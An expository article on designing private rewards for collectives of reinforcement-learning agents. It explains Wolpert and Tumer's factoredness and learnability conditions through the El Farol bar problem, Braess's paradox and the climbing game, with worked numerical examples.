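# Factoredness and learnability: designing private utilities for collectives of learning agents

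## Many learning agents and one overall goal

A collective is a large group of learning programs, called agents. Each agent learns by trial and error to raise its own score, its private utility. A designer outside the group judges the whole collective by one score, the world utility. The private utilities can differ from the world utility, and someone has to choose them. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, began developing a theory of how to do so. The theory is based on two conditions: whatever raises an agent's private utility must also raise the world utility (factoredness), and the agent must be able to detect how its own actions affect its private utility (learnability).

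*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compares a collective of agents to a company. The company's profit is the world utility, the employees are the agents, and their pay packages are the private utilities. A chief executive who gives employees stock options is trying to make what is good for them good for the company too.

### How one agent learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent does not know these values at first and has to estimate them from the rewards it receives. It therefore has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest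 estimate so far, it might never find out that another was better.

The best-known method is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values and corrects one entry after every step. When each round is a single decision with no consequences for the next, the correction is just

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · [r − Q(a)],

where a is the action the agent took, r the reward it received and α a step size between 0 and 1. If the estimate stands at 2, the reward is 3 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.1. (In longer tasks the value of the best next action, usually at a discount, joins r inside the bracket.) For exploration, Wolpert and Tumer's simulated agents use the Boltzmann rule, which picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). The "temperature" T sets how adventurous the agent is. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action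 with the highest estimate.

Nothing in this procedure depends on where the reward comes from. The agent learns to raise whatever number the designer feeds it.

### The design problem

One obstacle to having a single learner run the whole system is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (Amato, 2026, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). A group of 168 agents with seven actions each has 7^168 joint actions, roughly 10^142, and no learner can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

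Communication can also be an obstacle to central control. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) gives the example of someone steering a Mars rover by joystick who sees the terrain change ahead and turns six minutes too late, because the signal takes that long to cross space. Even a central computer with a good connection to every part may lack the power to work out what each part should do, or its programmers may have no algorithm to run on it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes these last two difficulties as "we aren't smart enough" and "we don't know what to think".

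The designer gives each agent its own learner, with a set of actions small enough to search realistically. The task determines the world utility and the learning algorithms are standard ones, so the designer only has to choose what each agent learns to raise. In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) ask roughly which private utilities will lead to a high world utility if the agents are able to raise their own utilities.

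The designer assumes that the learners are individually fairly good at what they do and concentrates on what they should be doing. This assumption replaces a detailed model of the system, which is usually out of reach for a large network or a team of robots on another planet. Engineers can also tailor each agent's goal by hand, and Tumer and Agogino grant that this works in some domains. But they object that it requires laborious modeling of the system, and that the result tends to be brittle, slow to adapt and hard to scale up.

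Choosing goals for a collective of learning agents is an inverse problem, whereas most neighbouring sciences work on the forward problem. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* distinguishes the two. The forward problem is to predict what the whole will do, given the agents and their goals. Ecologists work on it when they study interacting species, as do game theorists when they look for the outcome of a game with known payoffs. The inverse problem is to find goals for the agents that produce a desired behaviour of the whole.

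Mechanism design, the part of economics that covers auctions and optimal taxes, tackles an inverse problem and is the closest related field. But it deals mainly with people, who already have preferences and may have reasons to hide them, so many of its methods are designed to get honest answers from them. The designer of an artificial collective can choose the agents' whole "psychology". As Wolpert and Tumer point out, these agents have no prior preferences on which to superimpose incentives, so the designer doesn't need methods for getting honest answers.

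The obvious choice is to give every agent the world utility as its private utility. Wolpert and Tumer call this a team game, though team reward is a plainer name. It is still the standard starting point. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning as the case in which all agents share a single joint reward.

### The programme at NASA Ames

Wolpert and Tumer named their programme COllective INtelligence, or COIN. Their 1999 survey defines a COIN as a large system of interacting computational processes with little or no central communication or control, together with a world utility that rates the system's possible histories. They reviewed economics, game theory, population biology, swarm intelligence, statistical physics and several other fields for a ready-made method of designing such systems, found none that covered the general problem, and set out their own mathematical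 framework. The 2001 paper on payoff functions restated that framework in a more compact, probabilistic form and derived new private utilities from it. Later papers mostly used the word "collective" instead of the acronym.

The first tasks were engineering problems. In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank studied packet routing, where each router chooses which neighbour to send its incoming traffic to. In their simulated networks, the world utility is the total delay of all traffic, which the designer wants to keep low. Conventional routers send each packet along what looks like the quickest path for that packet, ignoring the bottlenecks this may create for other traffic. Such networks are open to Braess's paradox, in which adding a link makes traffic slower overall. The problem lies in the goal the routers are given, since they pursue it competently.

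Other examples from the work at NASA involve space missions. For a constellation of communication satellites, Tumer and Wolpert propose as world utility the amount of information transferred, perhaps with more weight on important data. For a team of planetary rovers, it could be the quality of the scientific data they collect. Tumer and Agogino simulated the rover task on a grid, where agents pick up tokens of differing value during an episode of limited length, much as rovers with limited power would gather rock samples. The practical need behind these examples remains. Describing a project on autonomous satellite swarms at the same research centre, NASA notes that operators on the ground typically command each spacecraft individually, which becomes harder as swarms grow and their tasks get more complex.

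### Moves, utilities and equilibria

The joint move z is the complete list of what all agents do. Agent i controls the part z_i, and the other agents control the rest, z_-i. The world utility G(z) and each private utility g_i(z) assign a number to each joint move, and g_i may depend on the entire joint move, including parts that agent i cannot influence. (The early papers use ζ for the joint move and η for an agent; *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* uses z. The private utility is also called the "payoff" or "personal utility".) In a task that unfolds over time, z can cover the whole history of the system. The value of a utility at a single time step is then a reward, the number r in the learning rule above.

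Game theorists usually expect a group of competent learners to end up at a Nash equilibrium, a joint move at which no agent could raise its own private utility by changing only its own move. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their moves. A game may have several equilibria, and real learners need not reach any of them. Still, an equilibrium is a natural stopping point for agents that keep improving their own private utilities, though it is not guaranteed to be good for the group.

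The tragedy of the commons is the standard example of a bad Nash equilibrium, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each can add one cow. A cow earns its owner 1 and does 3 worth of damage to the grass, which all ten bear equally at 0.3 each. The owner gains 0.7 by adding the cow, whatever the others do. So all ten add one, and each ends up with 1 − 3 = −2, compared with 0 if nobody had. This is a Nash equilibrium because no herder can do better by backing out alone. If G is the herders' total income, it falls from 0 to −20.

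Human societies deal with such cases by changing what people stand to gain. Tumer and Agogino cite the American rules against insider trading. A trade that once enriched the trader while hurting the economy may now lead to prosecution, which brings private and public interest closer together. Regulators can only add penalties and rewards to desires people already have, whereas a designer who writes every g_i from scratch can choose which joint moves are equilibria.

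### The bar problem

Much of the theory's testing used variants of a toy problem that the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994 and named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each evening everyone decides separately whether to go, and going is worthwhile only if attendance stays below the bar's capacity. A prediction that most people share turns out wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet evening and stay home if they expect a crowd.

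In the version that Wolpert and Tumer use in the survey, each agent picks one of seven nights on which to visit the bar in the coming week. A night with y guests is worth

v(y) = y · exp(−y/c),

and the week's contribution to the world utility is the sum of this value over the seven nights. With few guests the evening is dull and v is small. Extra guests raise it until y = c, after which crowding wins and v falls towards zero. (The slope of v is exp(−y/c) · (1 − y/c), which changes sign exactly at c.) At the end of the week each agent receives a reward, corrects its estimate for the night it chose, and picks again. It never sees a model of the bar or a forecast of attendance, only its own past rewards.

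The survey sets c = 6 and uses 168 agents, four times as many as would fill all seven nights to their ideal level. If the agents spread out evenly, 24 come each night, every night is overcrowded, and the week is worth about 3.1. The best possible week has 6 agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all on the seventh. It is worth about 13.2, nearly all of it from the six good nights. G doesn't depend on which agents attend the overcrowded night or which night that is, so the group has an enormous number of equally good solutions and no one to tell the agents which one to adopt.

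Two variations recur. In the first, from the survey, only one night counts towards G, with seven times its usual weight. In the second, each agent chooses a set of nights. Wolpert and Tumer run this version with 60 agents in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. The set contains one to six nights, depending on the experiment, and c rises from 3 to 15 to keep the crowding comparable.

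The survey compares three rewards that each agent could receive at the end of the week. Let d be the night agent i chose and x_d the number of guests that night, including agent i.

- **An equal share of the night's value.** The guests divide v(x_d) evenly among themselves, so each gets v(x_d)/x_d, which simplifies to exp(−x_d/c). If everyone receives this reward, the private rewards add up exactly to the week's world utility.
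- **The whole of G.** Every agent receives the total for all seven nights, whichever night it chose. This is the team reward.
- **G minus G without the agent.** The designer computes the week's total as it was, computes it again as if agent i had stayed at home, and pays out the difference. The other six nights are the same in both totals and cancel, which leaves v(x_d) − v(x_d − 1).

The rewards can differ greatly for the same behaviour. The table shows what one agent would receive in two different weeks, with c = 6 and 168 agents.

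| Reward | 24 guests every night | Best possible week, agent on a night with 6 guests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.018 | 0.368 |
| Whole of G | 3.08 | 13.24 |
| G minus G without the agent | −0.058 | 0.034 |

The negative entry means that on a night with 24 guests, the bar would have been better off if that agent had stayed home. The rewards also differ in the information they require. Computing an equal share or a difference requires only the attendance on the agent's own night, while computing the whole of G requires the attendance on all seven nights, which someone has to collect and broadcast.

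## Factoredness: when raising the private utility raises the world utility

Suppose six guests are at the bar on Tuesday, a seventh agent is still at home, and c = 6 as before. With six guests, G is 6 · exp(−1) = 2.207. If the seventh agent joins them, G falls by 0.027 to 7 · exp(−7/6) = 2.180. Under equal shares, that agent receives 2.180/7 = 0.311 for going and 0 for staying home. An agent with this reward learns to go, even though going lowers G.

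Equal shares therefore violate factoredness. To state the condition exactly, take any two joint moves z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does. The private utility g_i is factored if

sgn[g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] = sgn[G(z) − G(z′)]

for every such pair, where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The collective is factored if this holds for every agent. In words, when one agent changes its move and the others keep theirs, its private utility and the world utility must both rise, both fall or both stay put.

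The condition requires g_i to rise when G rises and fall when G falls, but the amounts can differ. A change that adds 0.001 to G may add 1,000 to g_i, or the reverse. If a change leaves G the same, it must also leave g_i the same.

In a task that unfolds over time, a change at one moment has later consequences, so Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, compare whole histories. They change one agent's state at one time step, let the system run from there, and require that g_i end up higher exactly when G does.

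### Intelligence as a percentile

The same condition has a second form, which uses a quantity that Wolpert and Tumer call intelligence. The name is a little misleading, because it grades a move and not the agent's abilities. Hold the other agents' moves fixed and list everything agent i could have done. Its intelligence for a utility U is the fraction of those moves that would have done no better than the move it made:

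ε_i,U(z) = (number of moves z′_i with U(z′_i, z_-i) ≤ U(z)) / (number of moves open to agent i).

The agent's actual move counts as one of the moves. The general definition replaces the count with an integral, so the designer can give some moves more weight or leave out moves that the agent would never consider. In an example from the 2001 paper by Wolpert and Tumer, 60% of an agent's alternatives would have given a lower utility, so its intelligence is 0.6. Its intelligence would be the same whether it chose the move through learning or by luck.

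An intelligence of 1 means that no other move would have been better. If every agent has intelligence 1 for its own private utility, the joint move is a Nash equilibrium. Much more commonly, learners are fairly good but not perfect, and their intelligence is below 1.

The bar problem shows how much an agent's intelligence for g_i can differ from its intelligence for G. Each of the 168 agents has seven possible moves, one for each night of the week. The table gives their intelligence under equal shares in the two weeks considered earlier.

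| Week and agent | Intelligence for the equal share | Intelligence for G |
|---|---|---|
| 24 guests every night, any agent | 1 | 1/7 |
| Best possible week, agent on a night with 6 guests | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible week, agent on the night with 132 guests | 1/7 | 1 |

In the even week, an agent that switches nights becomes the 25th guest on its new night, and its share drops from 0.018 to 0.016, so it stays where it is. Yet any such switch would raise G by about 0.006, because the night it leaves gains more than the night it joins loses. In the best week, the 132 agents on the crowded night are where the designer wants them, but each receives almost nothing and could get 0.311 by becoming the seventh guest on another night.

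In a factored system these two columns would be identical, because g_i and G rank agent i's moves in the same order, and so the fraction of moves that do no better than the one it chose is the same for both. Wolpert and Tumer conclude in their 1999 survey that a learner that beats most alternative programs at raising a factored g_i also beats most of them at raising G, given what the rest of the system is doing. The designer can then concentrate on making the learner good at raising g_i.

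Conversely, equal intelligences imply the sign condition only if they are equal at every move the agent could make, with the others' moves fixed. Suppose an agent has three moves for which G is 1, 2 and 3 and g_i is 1, 3 and 2. At the first move both intelligences are 1/3, since the other two moves are better on either measure. But switching from the second move to the third raises G and lowers g_i, which violates the sign condition. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, defines factoredness as equality at every move and derives the sign condition from it. He notes that his earlier definition, which compared the alternatives only with the actual move, was weaker.

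### Which private utilities are factored

The sign condition tests a given private utility, but a designer would like to know all the candidates. Theorem 1 of the survey supplies them. For a single round of simultaneous moves, it amounts to this: a collective is factored if and only if, for every agent i,

g_i(z) = Φ_i(z_-i, G(z)),

where the function Φ_i strictly increases in G when z_-i is fixed. The agent's own move may affect its private utility only through its effect on G.

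One direction of the proof is immediate. Suppose g_i has this form and agent i changes its move while the others keep theirs. The first argument of Φ_i stays the same, so g_i rises, falls or stays the same whenever G does, which is the sign condition.

For the other direction, suppose the sign condition holds, and fix z_-i. If two moves of agent i lead to the same G, the difference in G is zero, so the difference in g_i is zero too. All moves that lead to a given value of G therefore give agent i the same private utility. This makes it possible to define Φ_i(z_-i, x) as the private utility agent i gets from any move that produces G = x. A move with a higher G has a higher g_i, again by the sign condition, so Φ_i strictly increases in G. This completes the proof. (In the survey's version for tasks that unfold over time, Φ_i may also depend on everything that happened before the agent's move.)

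The theorem allows many private utilities, because Φ_i can be a different increasing function for each combination of the other agents' moves. For example, the designer can multiply G by any positive factor and add any amount, and both may depend on what the others do. The team reward, Φ_i = G, is the simplest case, though in a large group it gives each agent only a weak signal about its own actions. The third reward from the bar problem, G minus G without the agent, is also factored, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own move.

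Factoredness also guarantees that the best joint move is an equilibrium. At the maximum of G, no agent can raise G by changing only its own move, so none can raise its private utility that way either. Equal shares lack this property. Even in the best possible week, 132 agents could each raise their private utility by changing only their own move.

### Private utilities that add up to the world utility

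Equal shares add up to G, but this doesn't guarantee that an agent who raises its own share also raises G. The survey discusses a more general version of this property, called weak triviality. A system is weakly trivial if G is at least as high at z as at z′ whenever every agent's private utility is at least as high at z as at z′. This holds when G is the sum of the private utilities, or any other function of them that never decreases when one of them increases.

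Rush-hour traffic is weakly trivial if the world utility is the sum of the drivers' own utilities, yet it still jams. The routing paper by Wolpert and Tumer gives a numerical example of Braess's paradox. Six drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, where each driver's delay is 10x when x drivers use it, and a long road, where the delay is 50 + x. With three drivers on each route, every driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new road, with a delay of 10 + x, links the two routes so that a driver can take both narrow roads. At the new equilibrium, two drivers use each of the three paths, and every driver's total delay is 92.

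The sign condition fails here. If one driver gives up the shortcut and returns to an old route, that driver's cost rises from 92 to 93, but the total cost for all six falls from 552 to 524. The driver's private utility falls while the world utility rises, even though the private utilities sum to the world utility. All six would be better off if none of them took the shortcut. Weak triviality covers that change, but no driver can make it alone. The herders sharing a pasture are in the same position.

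Weak triviality helps when agents accept only changes that are certain not to hurt anyone. The survey's example is a market in which contracts guarantee that each trade happens as agreed. If every agent accepts only trades that raise its own utility, and each trade affects only the agents making it, a round of trading cannot lower G. Most learning agents have no such guarantees.

The survey mentions another candidate that uses intelligences instead of private utilities. A system is coordinated if G is at least as high at z as at z′ whenever every agent's intelligence for its private utility is at least as high at z as at z′. This is a sensible requirement because a designer can't assume that every agent will get a large reward, but can assume that good learners will do nearly as well as the others' behaviour allows. The road network fails this test too. When all drivers ignore the new road,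 each has intelligence 2/3, because one of the three paths (the shortcut, at a cost of 81) would be better. At the equilibrium with the new road, each has intelligence 1, but the total cost rises from 498 to 552.

Weak triviality and coordination both compare joint moves in which any number of agents may act differently. Factoredness compares only joint moves that differ in a single agent's move. This is closer to how an independent learner works, since it tries changes in its own behaviour and sees whether they raise its private utility.

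### Potential games

Factoredness is closely related to the game-theoretic idea of a potential game, in which a single function, the potential, tracks what each player gains or loses by changing its own move. In an exact potential game, the change in the potential equals the change in the player's utility. In an ordinal potential game, only the signs of the two changes have to agree. A factored collective is therefore an ordinal potential game whose potential is the world utility. The survey and the later papers use "exact potential game" as another name for the team reward, but the term is broader, since the players in an exact potential game can have quite different utilities.

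The potential also need not be anything the designer cares about. The bar problem with equal shares is an exact potential game. Its potential is

P(z) = Σ_d [exp(−1/c) + exp(−2/c) + … + exp(−x_d/c)],

summed over the seven nights d. When an agent moves from one night to another, P loses the last term for the old night and gains a new term for the new one. Those terms are exactly the agent's old and new shares. Agents that keep improving their shares one at a time thus push P upwards and end at an equilibrium.

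P and G reach their maximums in different weeks. With 24 guests on every night, P is at its maximum of 37.9, but G is only 3.1. In the week that maximises G, G is 13.2 and P is 26.4. Every improvement an agent makes to its own utility raises P, so these improvements cannot cycle, but raising P does not always raise G. A proof that a set of private utilities defines a potential game shows that an equilibrium exists, but the designer still has to check whether raising the potential also raises G.

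### Measuring partial alignment

The strict condition is a yes-or-no matter, and many useful private utilities satisfy it only some of the time. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, define a degree of factoredness for this purpose. They start from a joint state z and compare it with alternatives z′ that differ only in agent i's part. The degree is the fraction of those alternatives for which

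(g_i(z) − g_i(z′)) · (G(z) − G(z′)) > 0,

that is, for which both utilities change in the same direction.

With equal shares, the degree of factoredness differs greatly between agents. In the best possible week, the degree over the six alternative nights is 1 for each of the 36 agents on the good nights, since any switch lowers both their share and G. It is 0 for each of the 132 agents on the crowded night, since any switch raises their share but lowers G. The average over all agents, about 0.21, would hide this difference.

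Agogino and Tumer make use of this dependence. They simulated thirty rovers that observe points of interest, with a world utility that counts only the closest observation of each point. One of the rewards they examined pays a rover for its own observations as if it were alone. They let the rovers act at random, estimated the degree of factoredness in the states that came up, and plotted it against how close a rover was to points of interest and to other rovers. In some of these regions the solo reward agreed with G less often than chance. The formulas make it easy to see how this can happen. If another rover is already closer to a point, a rover that approaches it raises its own reward and usually leaves G unchanged, and the formula counts such ties as disagreement. (Taken literally, it even gives the team reward a degree below 1 wherever some of an agent's moves tie.)

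Later papers do not all compute this fraction over the same pairs. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues, 2022) uses all pairs of joint moves, including those in which every agent's move differs. This can change the result. For example, a private utility equal to G plus a large bonus that depends only on the other agents' moves is perfectly factored by Theorem 1. But in pairs where the others' moves also differ, the bonus can outweigh the change in G, and the all-pairs fraction then falls below 1. Figures from the two formulas are therefore not comparable, and only the formula that changes one agent's move at a time measures the property in the theorem.

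Wolpert lists several other measures in a footnote. One is the average amount by which agents' intelligence for G exceeds their intelligence for g_i. This average is zero for a factored system, and he calls a system "super-factored" when it is positive. But positive and negative gaps can cancel. In the bar with equal shares, an agent's gap is −6/7 in the even week and +6/7 on the crowded night of the best week.

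### Getting stuck below the maximum

If a collective is factored, its Nash equilibria are exactly the joint moves at which no single agent can raise G. Wolpert and Tumer describe them as local maxima. Wolpert more carefully calls them maxima along each agent's own coordinate, because G may still rise, sometimes by a lot, when several agents change together.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrates it with the climbing game. Two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions. Because the reward is shared, the game is perfectly factored.

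| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but the agents have to find it by trial and error. Early on, each explores more or less at random. Against a random partner, a0 yields −6.3 on average, a1 yields −7.7 and a2 yields 3.7. For B, the averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore soon prefer their third action and settle on the cell worth 5. This cell is not an equilibrium, and as B keeps exploring, it finds that b1 yields 6 against a2. After B switches, A finds that a1 yields 7 against b1. They stay there because either agent would risk −30 by trying its first action alone, and only a simultaneous switch would bring them to 11.

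Claus and Boutilier prove that, if exploration declines in the right way, the probability that their learners reach some equilibrium approaches 1. They found no such guarantee that it is the best one. This holds both for learners that ignore their partner and for learners that observe the partner's actions and estimate a value for every combination. In a second game, with two equilibria worth 10 and a safe one worth 2, the agents reached the payoff of 10 less often as the penalty for failing to match increased.

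Newer methods still face this problem. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test whether algorithms can escape a poor solution. It lists the cell worth 5 as a local optimum, but one agent can raise the reward to 6 by changing only its own action. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) tests learners that adjust their action probabilities directly, by following an estimated gradient of the expected reward. In one of its tasks, two agents receive 0.9 if both reach a certain corner of a grid at the same time and −0.1 if only one does, and either can secure 0.1 by going to another corner. If the expected gradient points towards the safe equilibrium, the agents go there even when their estimates contain no sampling error, so more data will not help them.

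These agents have no conflict of interest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the poor equilibrium persists only because it is risky for one agent to leave it without the other. The usual remedies make agents optimistic, so that they judge an action more by what it could achieve with a cooperative partner than by its average result. In Claus and Boutilier's second game, two exploration rules of this kind led to a payoff of 10 every time. These remedies change which equilibrium the agents reach without changing the private utilities, which were already as well aligned as factoredness can make them.

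This limits Wolpert and Tumer's claim in the routing paper that a factored system can have no tragedy of the commons. The claim is right about the herders' kind of tragedy, in which an agent profits from a move that harms the group, but it does not mean that every equilibrium is good for the group. The climbing game, for example, is factored but not coordinated, since all intelligences are 1 at the cell worth 7 as well as at the cell worth 11.

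### Side effects on other agents and later times

Factoredness also permits one agent's gain to be another's loss. Suppose each agent in the bar problem receives G minus the value G would have without that agent, and one agent leaves a very crowded night for a night with five guests. The newcomer's private utility rises to 0.034, and G rises by about as much. The private utility of each of the five guests already there falls from 0.119 to 0.034. As Wolpert and Tumer point out, the loss in other agents' private utilities can be arbitrarily large. This is acceptable to a designer who cares only about G, but it would matter if the private utilities represented people's welfare.

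Simultaneous changes are a more practical difficulty, since in most of these systems all agents learn at once. Suppose the agents in the climbing game are at a2 and b0, where the payoff is 0. Agent A could raise it to 11 by switching to a0, and B could raise it to 6 by switching to b1. Either change alone would raise both private and world utility, but if both agents switch, the payoff falls to −30. The sign condition doesn't cover this case, because it holds the other agents' moves fixed.

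The same gap exists between an agent's earlier and later selves. Even when a private utility is factored at each time step, so that the agent can improve G at each step with everything else held fixed, a change that helps at one step can lower the utility the agent pursues at another. The survey's example is a person who heavily discounts the future, lives extravagantly now and is worse off later.

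## Learnability: how clearly an agent sees the effect of its own actions

The team reward is perfectly factored, but in a large group it is hard to learn from. Suppose 101 agents each pick 0 or 1, and G is the sum of their picks. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 always raises G by 1. But it observes only G, and if the other 100 agents pick by tossing fair coins, their total varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 5. The agent may pick 1 and see a G of 46, then pick 0 and see a G of 55, and from these two rounds it would wrongly conclude that picking 0 is better for the team.

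Wolpert and Tumer describe learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the effect of an agent's own moves on its private utility, and the noise is the effect of the other agents' moves.

### Computing the ratio

Take a joint move z and a utility U. Redraw agent i's move at random, leave the others' moves alone, and note by how much U changes, ignoring the sign. Average this over many redraws. Then do the reverse, keeping agent i's move and redrawing everyone else's. The learnability of U for agent i at z is

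Λ_i,U(z) = mean of |U(z′_i, z_-i) − U(z)| / mean of |U(z_i, z′_-i) − U(z)|.

In the coin example, suppose 50 of the 100 other agents have picked 1. If agent i redraws its pick, the pick changes half the time, and each change moves G by 1, so the numerator is 0.5. If the other 100 agents redraw theirs, their new total differs from 50 by 3.98 on average, which is the denominator. The learnability of G is then 0.5/3.98, or about 0.13. With 10,000 other agents, the average difference is 39.9 and the learnability is about 0.0125. For n other agents, the average difference is roughly √(n/(2π)), so learnability falls in proportion to 1/√n.

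The number of rounds an agent needs grows faster than that. To find out which pick is better, it can compare the average G after picking 1 with the average G after picking 0. The true difference is 1, and the error in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the agent needs about 400 rounds with 100 others and about 40,000 with 10,000 others, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of other agents.

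Stock options have the same weakness as a team reward. Wolpert and Tumer observe that options usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their actions affect the share price.

In the bar problem, the equal share is much more learnable than the whole of G. In the week with 24 guests every night, if redrawn agents pick each of the seven nights with equal probability, redrawing one agent's night changes G by 0.005 on average. Redrawing the nights of the other 167 agents changes it by 0.43, which gives a learnability of about 0.012. The same calculation for the equal share gives about 0.21, roughly 17 times as much, because an agent's equal share doesn't depend on attendance on the other six nights. However, rewarding agents with the equal share keeps them on overcrowded nights.

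Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, measured how badly dilution can affect learning. In one of their simulations, 50 agents each controlled a number and could raise it, lower it or leave it alone. An agent that chooses randomly among three moves has an average intelligence of 2/3. Agents given the team reward stayed at that level even after their learning algorithms were switched on.

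### Why a single value means little

Ideally, Wolpert and Tumer would choose private utilities by the intelligence that agents will reach with them. But that intelligence depends on the learning algorithm, and even someone who knows the algorithm in detail may be unable to predict it. Learnability is a substitute that requires only the utility and a range of moves to redraw from.

Multiplying U by a constant scales both averages equally, and adding a constant changes neither, so a designer can't make a reward more learnable by scaling it up. But learnability depends on the starting point and on how the moves are redrawn. If all 100 other agents in the coin example had picked 0, redrawing their picks would change G by 50 on average, and G's learnability would be 0.01 instead of 0.13.

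When moves are real numbers, differential learnability uses slopes instead of redraws. It is the size of the gradient of U with respect to z_i, divided by the size of its gradient with respect to z_-i. For a sum of real numbers, each slope is 1, so with 100 other agents the ratio is 1/√100 = 0.1. This version doesn't require a choice of distribution, but its value depends on units. If agent i's move is a distance, expressing it in centimetres instead of metres makes the slope, and hence the differential learnability, a hundred times smaller. The only meaningful comparison is therefore between two utilities at the same point, where this factor applies to both and cancels.

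The slope version, differential learnability, has two further weaknesses. First, it is normally zero where agent i's move is already the best one, however good the utility is, because the slope in that agent's direction is zero there. Wolpert and Tumer therefore advise averaging it over a region where agents can still gain. Second, it can miss the benefit of giving an agent more information. An agent that observes part of what the others are doing faces less noise, but the slopes at a given point may stay the same. The version with redraws can account for this by redrawing the others' moves only in ways consistent with what the agent observes.

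The 2001 paper on payoff functions instead uses opacity, which puts the noise in the numerator. For each redraw, it divides the change in U caused by the others' new moves by the change caused by agent i's new move, then takes a weighted average of these ratios. Opacity is only roughly the inverse of learnability, because it is an average of ratios and learnability is a ratio of averages. The two agree in the extreme case where U depends only on agent i's move, which makes opacity zero and learnability infinite.

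By 2003 Wolpert and Tumer had redefined learnability in a form closer to ordinary statistics. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* they take the difference in expected utility between two of agent i's moves and divide it by the typical standard deviation of the utility. In the coin example this gives 1/5 = 0.2 with 100 others and 1/50 = 0.02 with 10,000. They also state a stronger result for this version, that if one utility is more learnable than another for every pair of moves, it leads to higher expected intelligence, provided the designer scales it appropriately. Scaling matters under rules like Boltzmann exploration, where the probability of each move depends only on the ratio of estimated values to temperature. If a reward has a clear signal but tiny values, the agent will keep choosing almost at random unless the designer scales up the reward or lowers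 the temperature.

### When the two conditions conflict

In the coin example, an agent can have a private utility that is both factored and perfectly learnable. The designer sets g_i = z_i, so each agent receives its own pick. The other agents' moves don't affect this reward, and raising it always raises G.

Wolpert and Tumer show with a two-agent example that a private utility cannot always be both factored and perfectly learnable. One agent picks a real number x, the other picks y, and G = x·y. For the first agent's private utility to be perfectly learnable, it must be a function of x alone, say ψ(x). Raising x raises G when y is 2 but lowers it when y is −2, so factoredness would require ψ to both increase and decrease with x, which is impossible. If ψ(x) = x and y is negative, every change in x that raises the agent's private utility lowers G.

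The same reasoning shows when there is no conflict. A private utility that depends only on z_i always ranks agent i's moves in the same order, so it can be factored only if G's ranking of those moves also stays the same whatever the other agents do. Any function of z_i with G's ranking is then both factored and perfectly learnable. For example, the product meets this condition if y is always positive. But when G's ranking is fixed, the agent has no need to coordinate with anyone. In the bar problem, the best night depends on which nights the others choose, so no perfectly learnable reward is factored.

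The product also shows how noise can hurt an agent that has finished learning. Suppose both agents receive the team reward and y is 2 or −2 with equal probability. If the first agent cannot observe y before it moves, every x gives an average reward of zero, so more data won't help it choose. If it can observe y, it soon learns to give x the same sign.

Designers therefore usually have to give up some factoredness or some learnability. Wolpert and Tumer recommend giving factoredness more weight as the system approaches an equilibrium, so that it doesn't settle on the wrong one. A misaligned reward does less harm early on, when almost any clear signal is enough to start the agents learning.

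### The central equation

The 2001 paper brings both conditions together in what it calls the central equation. Let s stand for everything the designer chooses, in particular the private utilities. Let ε_g be the list of all agents' intelligences for their own private utilities, and ε_G the list of their intelligences for the world utility. The probability of reaching a given value of G is then

P(G | s) = ∫ dε_G P(G | ε_G, s) ∫ dε_g P(ε_G | ε_g, s) P(ε_g | s).

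The equation follows from the ordinary rules of probability and holds for any collective. By itself it predicts nothing, but it divides the designer's problem into three parts:

- **P(ε_g | s)** describes how well the agents do by their own private utilities. Learnability matters here, since agents with a noisy reward rarely find their better moves.
- **P(ε_G | ε_g, s)** describes how well agents do by the world utility, given how well they do by their own. In a factored system the two lists are identical.
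- **P(G | ε_G, s)** describes how high G is when every agent has done well by it individually. Neither factoredness nor learnability settles this, which is why the agents in the climbing game can get stuck at the worse of its two equilibria.

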